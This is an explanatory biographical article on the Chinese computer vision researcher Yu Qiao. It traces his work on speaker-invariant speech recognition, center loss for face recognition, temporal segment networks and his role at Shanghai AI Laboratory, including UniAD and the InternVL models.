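# Yu Qiao (乔宇): career from computer vision research in Shenzhen to the leadership of Shanghai AI Laboratory

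## Who Yu Qiao is, and his training in Chongqing, Tokyo and Hong Kong

Yu Qiao (乔宇) is a Chinese researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. He is lead scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that opened in July 2020 and develops the Intern (书生) family of AI models. Before that he was a professor at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. As a young researcher he studied handwriting and speech, then faces and human actions. People outside computer vision are interested in his career mainly because, in Shanghai, he came to speak for one of China's leading laboratories on the safety of large AI models.

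He has published more than 600 articles, according to the biographical note in *PonderV2* (2023), a paper on three-dimensional vision by Zhu, Yang, Wu and colleagues. The computer science bibliography dblp, which lists him as *Yu Qiao 0001*, had recorded 138 journal articles and 425 conference papers by 2025. Most of the recent papers have many authors, and his name is at or near the end of the list, where laboratories usually put the senior people who supervise the work, so his name on a recent paper is weak evidence that he did the research himself. His part in the early work is easier to judge because he wrote much of it as first author with one or two colleagues.

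### Other people called Yu Qiao

Yu Qiao is easily confused with other researchers whose names are spelled the same way in Roman letters. The bibliography dblp lists five others under separate numbered entries, including one at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. The easiest to mistake for him is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also in Shanghai, who works on computer vision and pattern recognition too but received a doctorate from the National University of Singapore in 2004. Xiamen University has a staff page for another Yu Qiao (乔羽), a battery chemist who also took a doctorate in Japan. The second character of that name is 羽 rather than 宇, a difference visible only in databases that keep the Chinese characters.

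Even dblp seems to mix in papers by someone else with the same name. Its 2025 list for Qiao includes a paper on detecting driver distraction from eye movements, with a Yu Qiao as first author, and a related one on predicting traffic accidents. Neither the subject nor the coauthors fit the rest of the list, so both papers are probably another person's work. A few such errors hardly matter in a list this long, but they are a reason to treat totals as approximate, including the roughly 131,000 citations in labindex's unofficial profile, *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*.

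### Some terms

A computer receives a picture as a grid of numbers, with one or more numbers for the brightness of each point. Computer vision is the attempt to turn those numbers into a statement such as "this is a face" or "this person is swimming". This is difficult because the same face produces very different numbers in another light or from another angle.

Most vision systems now use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes the results on. Engineers choose the layout, and training sets the weights.

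Training requires a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network classifying a picture of a cat, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "cat". At a probability of 0.8 the loss is about 0.22, and at 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. A network can learn only what helps lower its loss, so researchers put much work into designing good loss functions.

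A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, such as images and text. Many models are both. VisionUnite, which Qiao published with Zihan Li and others in 2025, is a foundation model for ophthalmology that combines vision and language.

### Degrees and posts up to 2010

Qiao earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in engineering at Chongqing University in south-western China, according to the *People / Alumni* page of the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The page does not give years for either degree. He then went to Tokyo for a doctorate, dated 2006 in dblp, at the University of Electro-Communications, a national university.

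From 2006 to 2007 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Hong Kong MMLab, a computer vision group. Its page lists handwriting analysis and recognition first among his interests, ahead of statistical learning, computer vision and optimisation. People write the same character differently, and a program has to recognise it regardless of who wrote it. He would soon take up much the same problem in speech.

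The stay was short, but some connections lasted. Shifeng Chen, Chunjing Xu and Wei Zhang, who were in the Hong Kong group in those years, earned their doctorates there and moved to the related MMLab at SIAT, where Qiao also went. Dahua Lin, who finished a master's degree in the group in 2006, was still Qiao's coauthor on several papers in 2025.

His next post was at the University of Tokyo, but sources differ on which graduate school he joined. The Hong Kong MMLab says he left for the Graduate School of Frontier Sciences, while dblp lists Information Science and Technology. His own papers from the time are better evidence, and they list the Graduate School of Engineering. Qiao and Minematsu gave that address in *The general form of divergence invariant to transformations*, a July 2008 report, and again that September in a conference paper, *f-Divergence is a Generalized Invariant Measure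 Between Distributions*.

The most likely explanation is that the research group's address changed and Qiao stayed where he was. By 2009, Nobuaki Minematsu, the speech researcher he worked with in Tokyo, had changed his listed affiliation to Information Science and Technology but kept the same e-mail domain, as shown in *A Consideration of ASR Based on Animal Evolution and Human Development* (Minematsu, 2009). The Engineering affiliation is therefore secure for 2008, and Frontier Sciences may well be right for Qiao's arrival in 2007.

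His rank in Tokyo is unclear, because neither the Hong Kong MMLab nor dblp lists a job title for him there. A fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the public agency that funds many foreign postdoctoral researchers in Japan, would fit his career stage, but neither source mentions one and it remains unconfirmed. He still used the Tokyo address in 2009 and was publishing from Shenzhen by July 2010.

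### f-divergence, and recognising speech from any speaker

The same word sounds different from a man, a woman and a child. In the 2000s, speech recognition developers dealt with this mostly by collecting recordings from thousands of speakers and fitting statistical models to all of them. Minematsu thought people could not learn to understand speech this way. A child learns largely from its parents' two voices, yet Minematsu, Asakawa and colleagues (2010) pointed out in an overview that Qiao co-wrote that even a young child can follow a stranger on the phone. Some property of speech may therefore stay nearly constant from one speaker to the next.

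Minematsu had found a candidate in 2004 and 2005. Take two speech sounds and describe each as a probability distribution over acoustic measurements. One standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the Bhattacharyya distance, does not change when an invertible transformation (one that can be undone exactly) distorts the space of measurements. Qiao joined this programme in 2007 and asked a more general question: which measures have this property? The answer that Qiao and Minematsu reached is the family of f-divergences. For two distributions p and q, an f-divergence is

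D(p, q) = ∫ q(x) · g( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

where g is a convex function on the positive numbers with g(1) = 0. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times likelier the value x is under p than under q. The function g turns that ratio into a penalty, which is zero where the two distributions agree, and the integral averages the penalty over q. Different choices of g produce different well-known measures: t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, |t − 1| the total variation, and (t − 1)² the Pearson divergence. The Bhattacharyya distance is the negative logarithm of the integral with g(t) = √t. Strictly, √t is not convex and equals 1 at t = 1, but the proof of invariance needs neither condition.

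That proof is a change of variables. Let y = h(x) be an invertible transformation, and let p′ and q′ be the distributions after it. Then

p′(y) = p(x) · J(y) and q′(y) = q(x) · J(y), with x = h⁻¹(y)

Here J(y) is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of h⁻¹, the factor by which the inverse map stretches or shrinks volume near y. It appears in both densities, so it cancels in their ratio: p′(y)/q′(y) = p(x)/q(x). And because dx = J(y) dy, the weight q(x) dx equals q′(y) dy. Putting both into the definition gives

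∫ q(x) · g( p(x) / q(x) ) dx = ∫ q′(y) · g( p′(y) / q′(y) ) dy

which is the claim.

For example, suppose x runs from 0 to 2. Distribution p puts 0.8 of its probability evenly on the first half and 0.2 on the second, while q puts 0.5 on each. The ratios of p to q are 1.6 and 0.4, so the Pearson penalty is 0.36 in both halves and the divergence is 0.36. Stretching only the first half to three times its length lowers p there from 0.8 to about 0.267 and q from 0.5 to about 0.167, but their ratio is still 1.6 and the divergence is still 0.36. The gap between the two averages, a cruder measure, grows from 0.3 to 0.6.

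Qiao and Minematsu also argued the converse, that among measures that integrate a function of the two densities, weighted by one of them, only those of the f-divergence form are invariant. In outline, invariance means that dividing both densities by the same J must leave the function unchanged. Since J can be anything, it can be set equal to the second density, so the function depends only on the ratio of the two. The 2008 paper moves rather quickly from the equality of two integrals to the equality of their integrands. *A Study on Invariance of f-Divergence and Its Application to Speech Recognition* (Qiao and Minematsu, 2010), the later journal version, gives new proofs in both directions.

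A change of speaker behaves roughly like such a transformation. A longer vocal tract, for instance, shifts the acoustic measurements in a way that one can model as a mapping of the whole space. If h maps speaker A's sounds to speaker B's, each sound moves, but the divergence between any two of A's sounds equals the divergence between the corresponding two of B's. A recogniser can therefore compare the pattern of divergences instead of the sounds themselves. It does not need to estimate h explicitly, as the usual methods of adapting to a new speaker do.

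The program first converts a recording into a series of measurements of its spectrum. It then fits a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states, each with its own distribution of sounds. With 25 states per utterance and 13 measurements treated separately, 25 × 24 × 13 = 7,800 pairwise distances represent the utterance.

Qiao and Minematsu tested the idea on "words" made of the five Japanese vowels in every possible order, 120 in all. They chose vowels because these vary more between speakers than consonants do. Eight men and eight women said each word five times. Recordings from half the speakers served for training and those from the other half for testing, 4,800 utterances each. The share of words recognised correctly depended on the distance and on the method of classification:

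| Classifier | Bhattacharyya | Hellinger | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0% | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Nearest mean | 95.6% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Gaussian model | 96.4% | 56.6% | 96.4% |
| Random discriminant structure analysis | 98.2% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

Qiao developed the last method with Satoshi Asakawa and Minematsu in 2007. It uses 20 randomly chosen subsets of the distances. The best scores are high for speakers who were not in the training data, since guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

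Invariance doesn't guarantee that a measure is good at telling words apart. All three distances are equally invariant in theory, but the Hellinger distance performs very poorly with the Gaussian classifier. The paper defines it as 1 − e^(−B), where B is the Bhattacharyya distance, so B values of 3 and 6 become 0.950 and 0.998. This compression of large distances probably explains much of the loss.

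The theorem's guarantee also does not fully apply to the program. The theorem concerns the true distributions, but the program approximates each state by a Gaussian, or bell curve, and a non-linear distortion of a Gaussian is in general no longer Gaussian. Treating the 13 measurements separately further limits the guarantee to transformations that act on each measurement by itself. The guarantee also depends on the program cutting two speakers' utterances into matching pieces. On this last problem, Qiao, Minematsu and Hirose (2009) proved in *On invariant structural representation for speech recognition* that, in theory, cutting by maximum likelihood (choosing the division under which the recording is most probable) leads to the same structure.

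In the 2010 paper, Qiao and Minematsu reported that the invariant structure did better than hidden Markov models used in the ordinary way, then a standard technique for speech. The task was again connected Japanese vowels, which are much simpler than conversation with consonants and background noise, and Minematsu and colleagues called the implementation immature. Over the following decade, speech recognition moved in the opposite direction, towards neural networks and even more recordings. The work is more convincing as evidence of Qiao's own abilities than as an approach to speech recognition. The idea of speaker-invariant structure was Minematsu's, but Qiao was first author on the papers that generalised it, from the 2008 report to the journal article of July 2010, which already gave his address as SIAT.

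## Professor at SIAT in Shenzhen: recognising faces and actions in video

The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) was about four years old when Qiao arrived. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shenzhen city government and the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had set it up in February 2006 as a research institute with close ties to industry. By 2019 it had 1,908 employees and 1,456 students, according to its *Annual Report 2019*.

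Qiao moved to SIAT in 2009 or 2010 and became a research professor. By 2019 he also held two management posts. He was director of the Institute of Advanced Computing and Digital Engineering, one of SIAT's nine research units, with a team of more than 400. Within it he was executive director of the Center for Multimedia Technologies, which worked on computer vision and deep learning. Some profiles call him "director" at SIAT, but the head of SIAT as a whole was its president, Fan Jianping.

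labindex credits Qiao with founding the MMLab at SIAT as a satellite of the one in Hong Kong. The dates make it unlikely that he founded it. The alumni page of the CUHK Multimedia Laboratory has Shifeng Chen leaving for the "Multimedia Lab" in Shenzhen in 2008, when Qiao was still in Tokyo. The page may apply a later name to a group that was only just forming, but at least one of its researchers seems to have been there before him. If the SIAT MMLab and the Center for Multimedia Technologies are the same group, as seems likely, "executive director" is a safer description than "founder".

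There is better evidence for calling it a satellite. Tang Xiao'ou, a CUHK professor who supervised students in the Hong Kong MMLab, was also a vice-president of SIAT. Zhifeng Li earned his doctorate in the Hong Kong group and later became a professor at SIAT. Qiao gave CUHK as a second address on a 2016 face recognition paper with Li.

### Center loss

That paper addressed a problem specific to faces. A face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, whereas a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is used only on cats and dogs. The system therefore uses the network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature, and compares features. Two photographs of the same person should have similar features, even if the network was not trained on that person.

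Ordinary classification training does not guarantee this. It rewards the network for putting different people on different sides of a boundary, and a person's features can still spread widely on the correct side. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, added a term that pulls them together:

L = L_S + (λ/2) · Σ ‖xᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖²

L_S is the usual classification loss, xᵢ is the feature of the i-th photograph, yᵢ is the person in it and c(yᵢ) is that person's centre, a point that the program learns during training. The added term, without its weight λ, is the center loss, which is half the sum of the squared distances between features and their centres.

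Earlier methods also tried to bring a person's features together, but they compared photographs in pairs or threes, whereas center loss compares each photograph with a single point. The main training set had about 700,000 images, which make roughly 245 billion possible pairs, so developers using the earlier methods had to choose carefully which ones to use.

Ideally the centre would be the average of all of a person's features, but recomputing it over the whole training set at every step would take far too long. The program instead uses the current batch of 256 images. If the batch contains n photographs of person j, the change is

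Δcⱼ = Σ (cⱼ − xᵢ) / (1 + n), and then cⱼ becomes cⱼ − α · Δcⱼ

where the sum covers those n photographs. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the person is absent, in which case the centre stays put. The number α, between 0 and 1, limits how far a few wrongly labelled photographs can drag a centre.

Suppose each feature has only two numbers and a person's centre is at (1, 1). The batch contains two photographs of that person, with features (4, 1) and (1, 4). Each lies 3 units from the centre, so the center loss is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9. The differences cⱼ − xᵢ are (−3, 0) and (0, −3), their sum is (−3, −3), and dividing by 1 + 2 gives Δcⱼ = (−1, −1). With α = 0.5, the centre moves to (1.5, 1.5), a third of the way to the average of the two features. This lowers the center loss to 6.5, even with the features unchanged.

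Training also moves the features, by changing the network's weights. The gradient of the center loss for the first photograph is xᵢ − cⱼ = (3, 0), so these changes tend to shift that feature left, towards the old centre. If both features moved a tenth of the way, to (3.7, 1) and (1, 3.7), the loss would fall further, to 5.09.

Center loss does not work by itself, because a network can make it zero by giving every face the same feature. The classification loss keeps different people's features apart, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Wen and colleagues used λ = 0.003, so the starting loss of 9 in the example would add only 0.027 to the total. Accuracy stayed largely stable over a wide range of λ and α, which makes the method easier to reuse.

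For the main comparison, they trained three networks with the same layout but different losses. The contrastive loss in the table is one of the older pair-based methods.

| Test | Classification loss only | With contrastive loss | With center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, same person or not | 97.37% | 99.10% | 99.28% |
| YouTube Faces, same person or not | 91.1% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
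| MegaFace, finding the right person | 41.9% | 57.2% | 65.2% |
| MegaFace, same person or not | 41.3% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

Labeled Faces in the Wild consists of photographs from the web, and the test used 6,000 pairs. Center loss beat contrastive loss there by 0.18 percentage points, or about 11 pairs, which is too little to prove much. MegaFace is more informative. A system must find the right photograph among a million of other people, and the last row gives how many true matches it accepts while wrongly accepting one in a million false ones. Center loss beat contrastive loss by 6.5 to 8 points on the MegaFace tests. It also trained faster, in about 14 hours rather than 22 on two graphics processors.

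The networks tested on MegaFace were trained on 490,000 images. Google's FaceNet, trained on 500 million private images, found the right person 70.5% of the time, about five percentage points better than the network trained with center loss. Perhaps the best argument for center loss is that changing the loss function recovered much of the benefit of a huge collection of photographs. However, these results come from only one of MegaFace's three sets of distracting photographs.

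Center loss has an obvious gap, since its extra term pulls each person's features together but doesn't push different people apart. *RegularFace* (2019) described it as one of many recent attempts to tighten each person's cluster, and treated the separation between people as equally important. By then the field was moving to margin-based losses such as SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. These compare the angles between a feature and a reference direction for each person, and require the feature to be closer to the correct person's direction than to any other by a margin. The classification loss then both tightens the clusters and separates them, which leaves little need for separate centres.

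Yandong Wen was first author, followed by Kaipeng Zhang, Zhifeng Li and Qiao. Li was the corresponding author, the person who answers for the paper. Wen and Zhang probably did most of the technical work under the supervision of the other two. Qiao was corresponding author of the 2019 journal version, in which Wen and Zhang were listed as equal contributors. Li had moved to the technology company Tencent by then. Qiao's responsibility for the project is therefore well documented, but there is no good reason to credit him personally with the formula.

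Kaipeng Zhang, Li and Qiao also wrote a 2016 paper with Zhanpeng Zhang on finding faces and their landmarks with a chain of neural networks. In the center loss experiments, the group used that detector to locate the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth before aligning each face, so they had built both main parts of a recognition system.

### Temporal segment networks

Qiao's video research had started earlier and involved another Hong Kong connection. Between 2013 and 2016, Limin Wang, Qiao and Tang published at least five papers on recognising human actions, always listed in that order. The 2015 paper collected a neural network's outputs along the paths of moving points in a video.

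*Temporal Segment Networks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), written while Wang was at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, addressed a weakness of the neural networks then in use. Most processed only a single frame or a very short burst of motion, but one moment may not identify an action such as a dive, which has a take-off, a flight and an entry into the water. Processing every frame takes a lot of computation, most of it wasted because neighbouring frames are almost the same. Methods that tried to cover longer stretches usually handled 64 to 120 frames, which could still miss much of a long video.

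Their solution was to sample thinly across the whole video. The program cuts it into three segments of equal length and picks one short snippet at random from each. A network scores every snippet for every possible action, using the same weights each time. The program then averages the three scores for each action and converts the averages into probabilities:

Gᵢ = (1/3) · [Fᵢ(T₁) + Fᵢ(T₂) + Fᵢ(T₃)] and pᵢ = exp(Gᵢ) / Σ exp(Gⱼ)

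Fᵢ(T₁) is the first snippet's score for action i, Gᵢ is the average score, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all actions. The loss is −log p for the correct action.

For a video of a dive, with diving and gymnastics as the only possible actions, the three snippets might score 1, 3 and 2 for diving and 2, 0 and 1 for gymnastics. The first snippet, which might show someone standing on a platform, scores higher for gymnastics. On its own, it would give diving a probability of 0.27, with a loss of 1.31. The average scores are 2 for diving and 1 for gymnastics, so the video as a whole gives diving a probability of 0.73, with a loss of 0.31. Training adjusts the weights according to this joint result, so it no longer penalises the network heavily for an ambiguous moment.

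The system uses two such networks. One learns appearance from individual colour frames, and the other learns motion from optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. To classify a new video, the system takes 25 samples instead of three, averages their scores and combines the results of the two networks, giving motion one and a half times the weight of appearance.

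Wang and colleagues tested the system on UCF101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, and HMDB51, which has 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films and the web. These were small collections for training deep networks, which easily memorise a small set of examples without learning anything general. Much of the paper therefore concerns ways to prevent that. An ablation study, which measures what each component contributes, gave these accuracies on one division of UCF101 into training and test clips:

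| Set-up | Appearance | Motion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier two-network system | 72.7% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| Deeper networks, trained from scratch | 48.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Appearance network first trained on still images | 84.1% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Motion network also started from image weights | 84.1% | 86.6% | 91.5% |
| Further measures against memorising | 84.5% | 87.2% | 92.0% |
| Three-segment training added | 85.7% | 87.9% | 93.5% |

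Wang and colleagues started the motion network from weights trained on images, even though optical flow looks nothing like a photograph. They rescaled the flow values to the range of ordinary pixels, averaged the first layer's weights across the three colour channels, and copied that average to every flow channel. This raised the motion network's accuracy by almost five points.

The segments that give the method its name added 1.5 points. Deeper networks and better training accounted for the other five points of the gain over the earlier system, so the paper's subtitle, *Towards Good Practices for Deep Action Recognition*, describes its contribution rather well. The result also depended on how the segments' scores were combined. Keeping only the highest score for each action gave 91.6%, worse than not using segments at all, and a weighted average gave 92.4%.

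Averaging also means that shuffling the three segments would not change the prediction. The network uses evidence from the whole video but ignores its order, although the paper presents the method as modelling long-range structure. Evidence without order was enough to recognise many actions in these datasets, because a pool or a bicycle already narrows down the answer.

The networks seemed to rely less on such clues after training with segments. Wang and colleagues generated images that strongly activated a network's output for a given action. For diving, the images from a network trained on single frames showed mainly water and diving platforms, while those from the network trained with segments showed human figures in several poses. They presented images for only five randomly chosen actions, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

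The final system, which added optical flow corrected for camera movement, reached 94.2% on UCF101 and 69.4% on HMDB51, averaged over three divisions of the data. The previous best results in the paper's comparison were 93.1% and 65.5%. The 93.1% came from another 2016 paper with Qiao as last author. An extended version, *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2017), raised the scores to 94.9% and 71.0%. It also reported first place among 24 teams in the video classification track of the 2016 ActivityNet challenge, which is stronger evidence than a comparison that researchers run themselves.

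From 2017 onwards, larger video collections made it practical to train three-dimensional convolutional networks, which process space and time together. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, largely took over in the early 2020s. Later systems still often sample frames evenly across a whole video, as Wang and colleagues' method did.

Qiao was fourth of seven authors. Wang was first, Yuanjun Xiong of CUHK second and Luc Van Gool of ETH Zurich last. Only Qiao and Zhe Wang listed SIAT as their affiliation. The order suggests that Wang and Xiong led the work and that Qiao was a contributing adviser. But Qiao had written earlier papers with Wang, so his influence on this line of research was larger than fourth place implies.

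### Prizes and titles up to 2021

Qiao received the Lu Jiaxi Young Researcher Award from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which labindex dates to 2012. If that date is right, the award came before center loss and temporal segment networks. A speaker biography on the University of Hong Kong's website confirms the award but gives no year. It also lists an undated title from China's Ministry of Science and Technology for young and middle-aged leaders in innovation, and a first prize for technological invention from Guangdong province, with Qiao as the principal contributor.

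According to the same biography, Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and the computer vision company SenseTime widely used technology from his research. Such biographies tend to be generous, but the link with SenseTime is well supported. SIAT ran a joint laboratory with the company, and their work won a second prize for technology development from the city of Shenzhen in 2019. The winning project was almost certainly one on understanding complex video, for which SIAT's annual report lists Qiao first and Limin Wang third.

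In 2021 Qiao shared a paper award from AAAI, a major annual conference on artificial intelligence. The HKU biography calls it 杰出论文奖, which can mean "outstanding" or "distinguished" paper award, though AAAI's own term was probably "distinguished". The biography does not name the paper, but it was most likely *Self-supervised Multi-view Stereo via Effective Co-Segmentation and Data-Augmentation*, which is about reconstructing three-dimensional shapes from several photographs and lists Qiao third of five authors.

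## The move to Shanghai AI Laboratory: his posts and the models he worked on

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020, during the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Its stated mission is to advance the basic theory and key technologies of AI and to build platforms that others can use. It trains large models, which few university departments can afford to do, and releases many of them for anyone to download.

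Tang Xiao'ou, the laboratory's director until December 2023, had been Qiao's colleague at SIAT and his coauthor on the early papers on human actions. Tang had also founded the computer vision company SenseTime. These connections probably helped bring Qiao to Shanghai, although there is no direct evidence of how he was recruited.

Tang died that December. Zhou Bowen (周伯文) became director and chief scientist on 1 April 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, an online CV. Zhou had spent 14 years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com before founding an AI company, Frontis.ai. He was still director and chief scientist in September 2026, when he gave the speech published as *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (周, 2026), on how AI and science can help each other.

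### Qiao's arrival and titles

Qiao joined Shanghai AI Laboratory between July 2020 and November 2021. The later date comes from *INTERN* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on general-purpose vision models by the laboratory and SenseTime, with Qiao as last author. None of his biographies gives a starting date.

He seems to have kept some kind of post at SIAT after the move, until at least late 2023, and may since have given it up. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on testing how well models understand video, lists SIAT as his second address. dblp lists both institutions as current, but such entries can go out of date, and labindex lists his SIAT professorship as past. By March 2026, at least one paper, *InternVL-U*, listed only his Shanghai address.

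HKU gives his Shanghai titles as 领军科学家 and 主任助理. The first, "lead scientist" or "leading scientist", is a senior research title that HKU also gives to Dahua Lin, Qiao's longtime coauthor. Zhou has a different title, 首席科学家, or "chief scientist".

The second title is harder to translate. It combines 主任 ("director") and 助理 ("assistant"), so it literally means "assistant to the director", but the usual English version is "assistant director". In Chinese institutions this is normally a management rank below deputy director (副主任), not a secretarial job, and the holder is not automatically next in line to be director. An assistant director helps the director run the organisation and often looks after particular areas of its work. HKU does not specify which areas Qiao looks after.

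The title also does not mean that he chooses the laboratory's research projects. Zhou told the reporters Fan and Jiang (范 and 江, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*) that academic committees led by younger researchers now set research directions, allocate resources and judge results in each field. Zhou is the laboratory's director and his account flatters it, but if it is roughly right, a senior manager there has less control over research than one at a traditional Chinese institute.

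The last dated confirmation of both titles is from July 2024, when Concordia AI (2024), an organisation that works on AI safety in China, called him "Leading Scientist and Assistant Director" in its account of a Shanghai forum. His affiliation is on record until March 2026. He may well still hold both titles, but that is an inference.

### UniAD: planning as the purpose of perception

A self-driving car has to work out what is around it, predict what will happen next and choose a path. Engineers have traditionally built a separate program for each of these jobs. The prediction program receives only the perception program's final output, such as a list of boxes around cars, without information about how uncertain that output is. Each program is also trained to do well on its own test, although some errors are much more dangerous to the driver than others. Misjudging the position of a cyclist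 ahead could be fatal, for example, whereas the same error about a parked car behind is usually harmless.

UniAD puts all these jobs into a single network and trains them together. Hu, Yang and colleagues described it in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which won one of the two Best Paper Awards at CVPR, the largest annual conference on computer vision. It works in these steps:

1. An encoder combines the pictures from six cameras into a grid of features that represents the surroundings as seen from above.
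2. A tracking module finds the other road users and follows them over time, while a mapping module finds lanes and crossings.
3. A motion module predicts several possible paths for each road user.
4. An occupancy module predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied over the next few seconds.
5. A planner chooses the car's own path for the next three seconds.

The modules pass each other lists of numbers called queries, for example one for each tracked vehicle. A query can carry more than a box can, such as signs that a car is about to turn. It also lets the training signal travel backwards. The loss is, in simplified form, a sum over the five tasks:

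L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

L_plan measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took, and adds a penalty for coming too close to other road users. If the planner passes too close to a cyclist because the cyclist's query encodes position imprecisely, L_plan rises. Training then adjusts the model's weights, including those of the tracking module that produced the query, so that the query becomes more useful for planning.

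Training everything at once was unstable, so Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, and then all five tasks for another 20. In the second stage they kept the encoder that turned camera images into a view from above fixed, so the planning loss could change how the tracking module used that view, but not how the encoder built it.

The main ablation used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. It compared the whole system with versions that lacked some of the modules or the links between them:

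| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All five tasks, with separate modules sharing one encoder | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| UniAD without occupancy prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Full UniAD | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The second row shows that training the same five tasks side by side made planning slightly worse than training it alone, so the benefit came from linking the modules and not simply from learning more tasks. Occupancy prediction barely changed the distance but cut the collision rate by 40%, though in a validation set of about 6,000 frames that is a drop from only roughly 43 collisions to 26.

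These collisions are also hypothetical. The recorded car always followed the human driver's path, so the test never showed what would have happened after a small planning error put the car somewhere else. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) showed a further weakness. A small network given the car's own recent motion and a simple command such as "turn left", but no camera images, planned paths about as close to the human driver's as those of much more elaborate systems. Much of the driving in nuScenes is fairly straight, and on such stretches the last few seconds are a good guide to the next three. The ablation is still useful for comparing versions of UniAD, but it is weak evidence that UniAD could drive a car safely.

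Qiao is 15th of the 16 authors. Hongyang Li is last, and HKU credits Li with leading the project and building the team behind it, OpenDriveLab. Qiao shares the award as a coauthor and senior colleague, but UniAD is not his system. HKU also links UniAD's influence to version 12 of Tesla's driving software. Both use a network trained to turn camera input into driving decisions, but this doesn't show that Tesla took anything from UniAD.

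### InternImage

Qiao's name comes last of 12 on *InternImage* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which fits a supervising role. The paper tested whether convolutional networks could compete with transformers at very large sizes. An ordinary convolution computes each output from a fixed square of neighbouring points, usually three by three. InternImage uses deformable convolutions, in which the network calculates from the image how far to shift each of the nine points and how much weight to give it. For a long, thin object, the points can spread out along its length. The largest version has about a billion weights and scored 65.4 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, a record at the time. The paper is closer to Qiao's earlier research than the language-based models that followed are.

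### InternVL: joining an image encoder to a language model

The InternVL models began in December 2023 with the paper *InternVL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues). Language models had grown to tens of billions of weights, but most multimodal models still used an image encoder with about 0.3 billion. Chen and colleagues trained a six-billion-weight encoder, InternViT-6B, to match pictures with their captions. The original model connected this encoder to a language model through another large network. From 2024 the group used a much simpler connection.

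Take a photograph of 448 by 448 points. The encoder divides it into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches, and describes each patch with 3,200 numbers. The program then joins every square of four neighbouring patches into one longer list. That leaves 256 lists of 12,800 numbers, and a quarter as many items for the language model to process. Next, a small network called a projector converts each list to the length that the language model uses for a word. Apart from some rescaling, it computes

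zⱼ = W₂ · g(W₁ · vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the j-th list from the encoder, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, g is a simple non-linear function and zⱼ is the result. The language model receives the 256 lists zⱼ as if they were words, together with the user's question, and writes its answer one word at a time. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | z₁, …, z₂₅₆, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where the w's are the words of the text and the sum covers the words the model has to produce. This is the same kind of loss as in classifying a picture, applied to each word in turn, and training can lower it by changing the language model, the projector or the encoder. InternVL's developers often trained the projector alone at first, because its initial output is meaningless to the language model and could damage what the other two parts had already learned.

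A page of small print would be unreadable at 448 by 448 pixels, so the program cuts larger pictures into tiles and adds a small copy of the whole. A page of 896 by 1,344 pixels becomes six tiles and one small copy, each of which produces 256 lists, for a total of 1,792.

This design makes it easy to change parts. The 26-billion-weight InternVL2 joins InternViT-6B to a 20-billion-weight language model from the laboratory's InternLM family, according to a table in *OIG-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models understand illustrated guides. Many of the larger models since then have used Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same table lists a 0.3-billion-weight encoder for the 9- and 14-billion-weight versions of InternVL3. The group had first argued for a much bigger encoder, but evidently found a small one good enough for its smaller models.

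InternVL3 (April 2025) differed from earlier versions more in its training than in its components. The developers had built earlier versions by teaching a finished language model to use pictures. InternVL3 learned from pictures and text together, using about 150 billion tokens of multimodal data and 50 billion of plain text, according to *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a representation of part of a picture. The developers then trained the model on 21.7 million example answers and 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

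The 38-billion-weight versions of InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 have the same encoder, and both use Qwen2.5-32B, although InternVL2.5 started from a version already trained to follow instructions. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions that include pictures, InternVL2.5 scored 63.9% and InternVL3 scored 70.1%. Because the models are otherwise similar, most of that gain must have come from the new training.

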